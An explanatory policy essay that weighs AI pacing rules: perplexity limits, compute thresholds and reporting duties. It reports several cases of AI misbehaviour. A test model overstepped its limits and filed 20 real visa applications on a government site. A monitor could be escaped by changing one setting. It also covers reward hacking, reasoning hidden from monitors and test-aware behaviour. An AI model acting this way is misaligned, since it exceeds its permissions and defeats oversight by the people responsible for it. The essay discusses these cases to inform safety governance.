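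He expects a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 to bring further "transformative capabilities" but does not know which, according to the passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). At the recent rate, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. He proposes that developers promise not to pass a limit until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as developing a successor to reading models' written reasoning.

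Pachocki wanted to base the limits on perplexity "and other measurements", but much of the criticism concerns a simpler rule that uses loss alone. He also acknowledged that laboratories' figures are hard to compare, do not show what a model can do in practice, and leave out progress made after pretraining, and that nobody knows how low loss can go.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's. He called loss an excellent research tool but thought it had serious drawbacks as a limit.

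His best evidence is a comparison between loss and a score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, the index uses a method from exam marking to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how able each model is on one scale, so models can be compared even if they have not all taken the same tests. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the scores from Anthropic's version of the index.

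| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. The leading models have gained about 16.6 points a year over the long run, so that gap equals about 16 months of progress. A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scores 12 points higher. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on ability but not an upper one. A model with a low loss will be fairly capable, but a model with a higher loss may be just as capable or more so.

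This result does not depend on Anthropic using a favourable scoring method. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, from the index's creator, Epoch AI, puts the four models in the same order, and its error ranges for GPT-4.5 and o3 do not overlap. Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.5.

Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning. Some of it may have come instead from the extra computing the o models use on each answer, since they reason at length before replying.

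The example also comes from a period when pretraining hardly improved. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. A limit on loss would have missed nearly all the important changes in those years.

In 2026 loss was a better guide to a model's score. According to 机器之心's account of Anthropic's charts, Claude Fable 5 had a loss of 0.250 and a score of 169.9, Fable 5.2 had 0.237 and 179.4, and the company's strongest internal model had 0.225 and 186.3. Anthropic measures loss on different data and in different units from OpenAI, so the two companies' losses can't be compared. Even among Anthropic's models, the gain in score for a given fall in loss varied a good deal. Fable 5.1 scored almost 5 points more than Fable 5 with a loss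 only 0.002 lower, while the internal model scored about 7 points more than Fable 5.2 with a loss 0.012 lower.

### How much would a limit slow progress?

If developers can keep improving models without lowering their loss, a loss limit slows them but does not stop them. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure by how much. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted the equation

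score = a + b × L + c × t

where L is the log-perplexity of the pretrained model, adjusted for differences in tokens, and t is the release date. The coefficient c shows how fast scores rose over time among models with equal loss. It came to 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so

6.9 / 13.3 ≈ 0.52

Capability at a fixed loss therefore rose 52 percent as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, had suggested that testing on computer code might distort OpenAI's figures, since newer models train on more code. Ivanov got much the same result with code, web pages and a mixture of other text.

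If the estimate carries over to the leading closed models, a loss limit would at best roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is not sure that it does, and there is good reason for doubt. None of his 19 models came from a developer under a limit, so the data can't show how a limit would change what developers do. If pretraining were capped, companies would put more money into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which might speed up progress at a fixed loss. That progress might instead slow down if reinforcement learning can improve a given pretrained model only so much.

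### Making a model look worse

A developer under a loss limit would want its loss to look high, and Kaplan argues that making it look high would do the developer almost no harm, because customers do not buy a pretrained model's predictions. The developer could change how it winds down pretraining, or train partly for another objective, and reinforcement learning could still produce an equally good product. A low capability score is harder to fake, because the developer would have to sell a worse model or lie about it.

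*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z can be extremely capable, but its perplexity is infinite because the formula includes the logarithm of zero wherever a Z appears. A subtler version would give one correct token in every 200 a probability of one in a billion, which would raise the model's loss by about 0.1. The loss of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra would then rise from 0.761 to about 0.86, close to that of GPT-4.5, a model almost two years older.

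An auditor who read the training code would probably notice a missing letter. Larsen and colleagues worry more about changes with an innocent explanation, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once or dividing text into tokens differently.

Differences in how models divide text into tokens already make their losses hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If two models have the same total surprise on a page, 90, they predict it equally well. But a model that divides the page into 100 tokens has a loss of 0.90, while one that divides it into 130 has a loss of 0.69, which is inside the range where Pachocki expects new capabilities. OpenAI staff replied that developers could easily adjust for this, and Ivanov did so in his study. But the rule has to include the adjustment, or developers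 would have a reason to choose longer tokens.

Requiring developers to publish loss without limiting it would create the opposite incentive. Investors and recruits might see a low loss as a sign of a strong laboratory, and developers would then compete to lower it. This is also risky, because OpenAI has found that models can do more reasoning without writing it down as their loss falls. A requirement to publish loss might therefore favour models that are harder to monitor, while a limit on loss might favour more reinforcement learning.

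### Is reinforcement learning the riskier path?

Kaplan expects developers under a loss limit to start with smaller, cheaper pretrained models and use much more reinforcement learning. They might also move some ordinary text prediction into the later stage, where it would not count. The rule would favour a technology because of what the measure leaves out, as happened with diesel cars and nitrogen oxides.

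Training is dangerous when a checker accepts programs that only appear to work, because the model is then rewarded for producing them, and more training strengthens the habit. Anthropic runs thousands of training tasks, and 机器之心 reports that Kaplan links some recent misbehaviour by models to faulty tasks.

He also gives four models' scores on Anthropic's automated audit for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. Anthropic had put all four through later training at about the same time. The smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67. The models with stronger pretraining behaved better, perhaps because they drew broader lessons from the same alignment training.

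Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Models may behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, and Fable 5.2, which scored best, was also the most aware of being tested.

A larger problem is that the comparison varies the pretrained model, whereas the claim is about the amount of reinforcement learning. A proper test would take several copies of one pretrained model and train each with a different amount of reinforcement learning. Researchers are only beginning to work out which pressures in training make bad traits more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure these pressures and notes that the field still relies mostly on qualitative arguments. Reinforcement learning can also make good behaviour more common, so more of it doesn't necessarily make a model worse.

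OpenAI worries more that stronger pretraining leaves monitors less written reasoning to read. Kaplan accepts that this is happening, and says Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 can control its written reasoning on request better than earlier models could. But he argues that pretraining also improves the models used as monitors, and that restricting pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted would be the greater risk. Both companies are describing real trends, but neither has shown which of the two dangers grows faster.

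In late November, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and put the effort into security and alignment research. If its reinforcement learning speeds up during the delay, that would give some support to Kaplan's forecast. But one company's voluntary pause is a weak test, because a company that chooses to slow down has less reason to look for a way around its own rule.

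### Is a flawed limit better than none?

Larsen and colleagues accept most of these criticisms but still think the limit would be worth adopting. They analyse a simple version where nobody trains a model with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They want AI development to slow down now because they think alignment, security and society's preparations are all inadequate.

They think gaming is manageable because the worst cases would probably come to light and developers could amend the standard as they learned. This depends on a competent outsider to judge, and Pachocki's post does not specify one.

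A harder problem is what they call overhang, in which researchers keep discovering better training methods while a limit holds but don't use them. On Ivanov's figures, a year under the limit would leave models 6.4 points behind where they would have been, and a developer that broke the limit, or a thief who stole the unused methods, could recover much of that in one jump. Larsen and colleagues reply that the extra time is still valuable unless the later burst does more harm than the delay did good. Developers might also lift the limit gradually, or never. Larsen and colleagues would much prefer a version that also restricted research on training methods.

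They argue that the loss limit is incomplete, not harmful, if it doesn't cover progress after pretraining. They think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, so a lasting slowdown would need other limits, and a loss limit could be the first of several.

This is their main disagreement with Kaplan. An incomplete limit does no harm if developers would have done the same reinforcement learning anyway, but its incompleteness does harm if the limit leads them to do more and that makes models more dangerous. Their case is therefore strongest for a limit that starts together with some check on later training. Kaplan wants something similar. He would track loss alongside capability scores after training, tests of whether models can evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

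In the comments on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman says he thinks perplexity is a bad basis for slowing AI and prefers caps on computing. Davidmanheim answers that perplexity is probably harder to game than most alternatives, but agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is not enough.

### Counting operations

California's SB 53 already uses a different number, training compute, to decide which models its reporting duties cover. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The count includes operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer applies to a preceding foundation model.

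If a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law covers the model. Moving work from one stage to the other would not change the total, so the threshold avoids the bias that Kaplan sees in a loss limit. The definition does not mention the computing that a developer uses for experiments or to generate training data, so a company might do a lot of both and still keep the counted total small.

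The main weakness is that a model can be very capable with less computation. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below the threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), their totals include reinforcement learning, so they are close to what the law counts. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov notes that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of the models.

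That distinction matters under SB 53. A developer counts as a frontier developer if even one of its models is above the threshold, but it must publish a risk summary on release only for models that are themselves above it. A company could therefore be covered by the law without having to publish a risk summary for most of its releases. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, also blames the threshold for leaving the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) from IT之家, another Chinese site.

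Better methods can improve models without more computation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public data and designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better designs 3.7 times, or about 44 times together. If the same were true at the frontier, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations with 2019 methods would need about 2 × 10²⁴ with 2025 methods, which is below even the European threshold of 10²⁵. Their experiments were ten million times smaller than that, so the gain at the frontier could be quite different. Kaplan forecasts that a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations on any one model.

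A threshold could in theory encourage companies to look for such efficiency, or to stop training just short of it. There is no evidence that any company stayed below 10²⁶ because of the law. If companies were doing so, we would expect a cluster of models just under the threshold, like the washing machines just inside an energy grade, but developers normally keep these figures secret. What Anthropic has disclosed suggests that it was not trying to avoid the threshold. Many of its models used considerably less than 10²⁶, and since June it has asked for the threshold to be lowered to 10²⁵, which it expects would affect it more than most of its rivals. Computing is also expensive, so developers have a reason to use less of it even without California's law.

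## How should a reporting duty be written to favour safer AI designs?

A reporting duty would favour safer designs most if it covered every model a large developer trains, required the developer to report how it built each model and what the model can do, and let outsiders check and compare the reports. No government has tried such a duty on AI, so the case for each option rests on evidence from older industries, about a year of experience with state law, and a good deal of reasoning.

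### Covering a model or a company

The best argument for applying the duty model by model is that regulators can count training operations. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) says computation thresholds are clear and verifiable, and for now prefers them, combined with other measures, to company-level thresholds. But California's threshold misses most of the models Anthropic released in 2026. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should cover large developers instead of particular models. If a developer had to report on everything it trains, it also could not shift work to exempt models, the way power companies moved emissions to plants too small to report.

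"Everything" should include models that the company has not released. In one Anthropic test, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. A duty that began only at release would not have covered this incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the case and the White House's response, which was to tell developers to disclose incidents immediately.

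Even a broad duty would miss developers in other countries. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that most leading models come from American and Chinese companies outside Britain's jurisdiction. Small, freely available models can be dangerous too. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a University of Toronto demonstration that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

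Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that American rules would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and worse methods to steal. This is a weak defence of a reporting duty, because reporting doesn't slow anyone down. A better reply is that a country can apply the duty to any company that offers a model in its market, as the EU does. That works for companies that want European customers, but does little about a model that anyone can download from abroad.

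### Capability alone, or how the model works too

A report on capabilities alone is short and can help a government judge when to worry. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, proposes mandatory reports of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles as a minimum. It also concedes that benchmarks often miss important capabilities. A larger problem for steering design is that capability scores give a model no credit for readable reasoning.

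Including results with safeguards on can help or mislead, depending on how developers present them. Suppose a model trained on filtered data scores 30 on a test of weapons knowledge with its safeguards off and 5 with them on. An unfiltered model with a better classifier scores 80 with safeguards off and 5 with them on. If both developers report only the score with safeguards on, the models look equally safe. If they report both scores, readers can see which developer changed the model and which put a control around it.

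*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, calls for developers to state the exact model version they tested and which safeguards were active. Even with the classifiers off, a model that has learned to refuse can seem less dangerous than it is. Testers therefore need a version without refusal training, which some developers already supply.

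Information about training data is harder to get in a useful form. "We filter harmful content" could describe a thorough effort or a list of ten banned words. A developer would have to name the subjects it removed and estimate how much of that material remained, and an outsider would have to check a sample.

### One score or several

Combining different dangers in one score hides the design choices behind it. Suppose a regulator averages a model's score for weapons knowledge with the percentage of misbehaviour that monitors miss. A model that scores 10 on weapons knowledge and 50 on missed misbehaviour gets the same average, 30, as one that scores 50 and 10. The first developer probably filtered its training data and the second probably kept its model's reasoning readable, but neither can tell from the grade what to copy from the other. A single grade is still easy for buyers and journalists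 to use. Letter grades did influence which appliances Europeans bought, and the Future of Life Institute already publishes a scorecard of AI companies' safety practices.

Separate results are more useful to rivals and researchers, provided developers run at least some of the same tests. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts and produced a three-page reporting template. It covers the number of questions, a sample question with the model's answer, the uncertainty in the score and how well people do on the same test. Developers would also state which result would rule a dangerous capability in or out, making a bad score harder to explain away afterwards.

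When customers pay for a dangerous skill such as hacking, an official table comparing scores could encourage developers to compete for first place. A legislature could publish comparable figures for weapons knowledge and monitoring, but collect hacking scores in confidence. Developers would still advertise their hacking scores, but the government would not publish a ranking.

### Public or confidential

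Factory emissions in America fell only after the government published the figures. That is the main reason to publish AI results too. Developers may share little unless required to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a framework in which the company decides what to tell governments about a dangerous model and does not promise to publish its evaluation reports.

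Whether the reported figures should stay confidential depends on the purpose of the reporting duty. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, considers publication desirable but less necessary than verification. That is right if the purpose is to enforce a limit, since only the auditor and the regulator need the figures, but customers and rivals also need to see them if they are expected to respond.

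Publication might help attackers, for example by revealing test questions about viruses or a gap in a company's monitoring. McCaslin and colleagues offer a good solution, which is to let developers leave hazardous details out of the public report if they give those details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute. That body then adds its own statement to the report. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) similarly recommends publishing how people built and checked a test, but not necessarily the questions still in use.

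The concern that rivals will copy published methods is harder to answer. A developer that spends heavily on a better way to filter data may lose its advantage if it has to publish the method, and gas companies experimented less once others could copy their drilling fluids. Requiring developers to publish only their results, not their methods, reduces this problem but also slows the spread of the safer method, so it only partly answers the concern.

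Redaction rules can undo a duty to publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that when the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI, the terms let OpenAI remove almost any non-public information from their report. The paper recommends a narrow right to redact sensitive material and says evaluators should state whether a redaction affects their conclusions.

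### Before training ends, or at release

Testing at release is simpler, and it measures the model that customers will use. But by then, changing how the model is trained is expensive. Suppose a training run costs $100 million and a test shows that the model has learned too much about viruses. Restarting with cleaner data wastes the full $100 million if the result comes at the end of the run, but $25 million if it comes a quarter of the way through.

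Early tests need not delay training. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, developers can give evaluators access to saved copies of a model while training continues, or run the evaluators' tests themselves. Evaluators could also read a sample of the reinforcement learning tasks and look for ones that reward cheating. But a half-trained model may not yet have the ability that matters, so early tests cannot replace the final one.

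A legislator could require developers to write a plan before training starts, listing the hazardous subjects they will leave out of the training data and explaining why they are keeping others. American states that required factories to plan as well as report seem to have achieved larger cuts in toxic releases. A plan also costs little compared with a training run, and developers would write it when the design is cheapest to change.

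### Self-reporting or outside checks

Developers know their own systems best, and California mostly relies on them to choose and report their tests. Scott Singer and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, call this approach "trust but verify" and want the state to strengthen its ability to evaluate. ARI objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI's description seems closer to the law's text, which does not require an audit.

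The value of an outside check depends on what the evaluator can see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, define three levels of access, from asking the model questions with little background information to inspecting its internal workings with full documentation. The European code calls only for "appropriate" access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a matching scale for audits, so that readers know what they must take on trust.

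A METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic testing the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. The researcher found that the monitor covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that an agent could escape it by changing one setting. An evaluator without access to the company's systems could hardly have found this.

According to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, but lawmakers are still learning about their pitfalls. An evaluator that hopes for more work from a company, or a job there, has a reason to soften its findings. A law could ban payments that depend on the result and make evaluators wait before joining a company they have assessed. Rotating evaluators would also help, but few people have the skills to do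 the work.

Reporting may also take time away from safety work, because the same specialists do both. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests standard contracts and a company employee to coordinate each review, but these save lawyers' time more than researchers'. A good inspection, however, is itself safety work. METR, for example, found a bug that left some of Anthropic's agents unmonitored, and the company fixed it within a day. Filling in forms about a test that nobody uses would have no such benefit, which is a reason to keep the duty short. Nobody seems to have measured how much safety work reporting displaces.

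### Investigating incidents

After an incident, investigators can find out which part of a model's design failed. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reports to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use, with independent investigations of the serious ones. Developers would have to preserve specified data, plan how to fix the failure and let a regulator check that they had done so. GovAI also wants governments to try safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly.

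These rules would favour safer designs only if investigators traced the cause far enough. If Anthropic had only blocked the State Department's website after the visa applications, the model would have been just as likely to use another live site. An investigator who asked why the model looked for a live site might recommend different training or fewer permissions.

### Accounting for computation

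A company can also report how it uses its computers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that developers log every computing job, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. In their example, 64 percent of computing goes to research that makes AI more capable, 19 percent to serving customers and 4 percent to research with little effect on capabilities, such as some safety work. An auditor would check the figures, and the company would describe about 30 randomly chosen projects from that 4 percent.

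Other rules may depend on these accounts, even though the accounts do not show whether a model is safe. Lifland gives the example of a promise not to use hidden reasoning, which a developer could break on machines that auditors do not see. If the accounts also separated pretraining from reinforcement learning, they would show a shift from one to the other, which a report on pretraining loss would not.

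Dean and Larsen admit that companies could mislabel work or use outside computers. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all a company's computing, the error could exceed the whole safety share in their example. They would first put the disclosure in the company's SB 53 framework and later move it somewhere with real legal liability, such as its financial reports.

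### A fixed test or scheduled revision

A fixed test lets people compare models over several years, but it may become less useful over time. Rules based on pretraining scale worked well while scale drove progress and regulators could track the scarce chips and energy it needed, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains. They work less well once progress comes from other sources. Singer and colleagues call the general problem an evidence dilemma, in which acting early risks entrenching poor policies and waiting leaves people unprotected.

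The usual reply is to make the rules easy to revise. The European Commission can change the AI Act's thresholds without a new law, while SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment, according to the Center for Data Innovation. ARI argues that a federal law would need to grant a similar power, because Congress can take years to amend a law.

A power to revise is not enough by itself. The Commission proposed to delay correcting its plug-in hybrid figures even though it had the data it needed. An expiry date would be stronger, since a poor test would then lapse unless the regulator acted to keep it. Running the old and new tests together on one generation of models would keep results comparable over time. *The Benchmark Ceiling* adds that organisations should report, as warning signs, a test's age, whether models have nearly reached its maximum score and whether its questions have leaked into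 training data.

### Silence about limits, or a stated trigger

A legislature that says nothing about future limits avoids fixing a number before it understands the danger. Companies may also report more candidly if a bad score cannot stop a release. But in America, the lack of a stated limit no longer means that companies can release freely, since the government regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria, according to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, adds that if nobody works out the details now, policymakers will turn to a flawed version later.

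What the trigger measures matters more than whether there is one. Suppose the law bars developers from releasing a model that can finish half of a set of long tasks alone unless monitors catch 95 percent of its misbehaviour in tests. Developers then have a reason to keep the model's reasoning readable, because that makes the 95 percent easier to reach. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) discusses a cap on the share of computing that goes to capabilities research, and a rule that developers may use only older models for AI research. Either might slow development, but neither directly rewards developers for filtering data or keeping reasoning readable.

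A stated trigger also gives developers a reason to fake a low score. A developer could give the model poor tools during the test, or train it to score just below the trigger. Outside testing should therefore come before the trigger takes effect. This is one reason to begin with measurement, even if it doesn't at first affect which designs developers choose. Larsen and Dean (2026), in the blog version of their proposal, expect that a later limit would be quicker to write and more workable if companies had already built and tested the auditing.

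### An illustrative form

The form below is an illustration that no one has proposed as a bill. Developers would complete it for each major model, including those they use only internally. The line on independent action would probably have the least influence, because customers want models that can work alone.

| Line | What the developer states | Who sees it | Design it would favour |
|---|---|---|---|
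| 1. Plan | Before training, which hazardous subjects it will leave out of the data and why it is keeping others | Public, with details for the auditor | Filtered training data |
| 2. Weapons knowledge | Scores on a shared test, first without safeguards or refusal training, then with both | Public | Filtered data, over an unchanged model with a classifier around it |
| 3. Independent action | How many long tasks the model finishes alone, and which tools, accounts and networks it can reach | Public, except hacking scores | Systems that predict without acting, or agents with few permissions |
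| 4. Oversight | Share of misbehaviour in tests that monitors catch, with and without the model's written reasoning | Public | Readable reasoning |
| 5. Training methods | Computing used for pretraining and for reinforcement learning, and the share of sampled tasks that reward cheating | Regulator and auditor | Reinforcement learning with well-checked tasks |
| 6. Incidents | Every serious incident and near miss, including in training, with its cause and the fix | Regulator, with a public summary | Models with safer training or fewer permissions, if investigators trace the cause that far |
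| 7. Checks | Who verified each line, what access they had, what the company redacted and when each test expires | Public | None directly, but it makes a design that only looks safer easier to spot |
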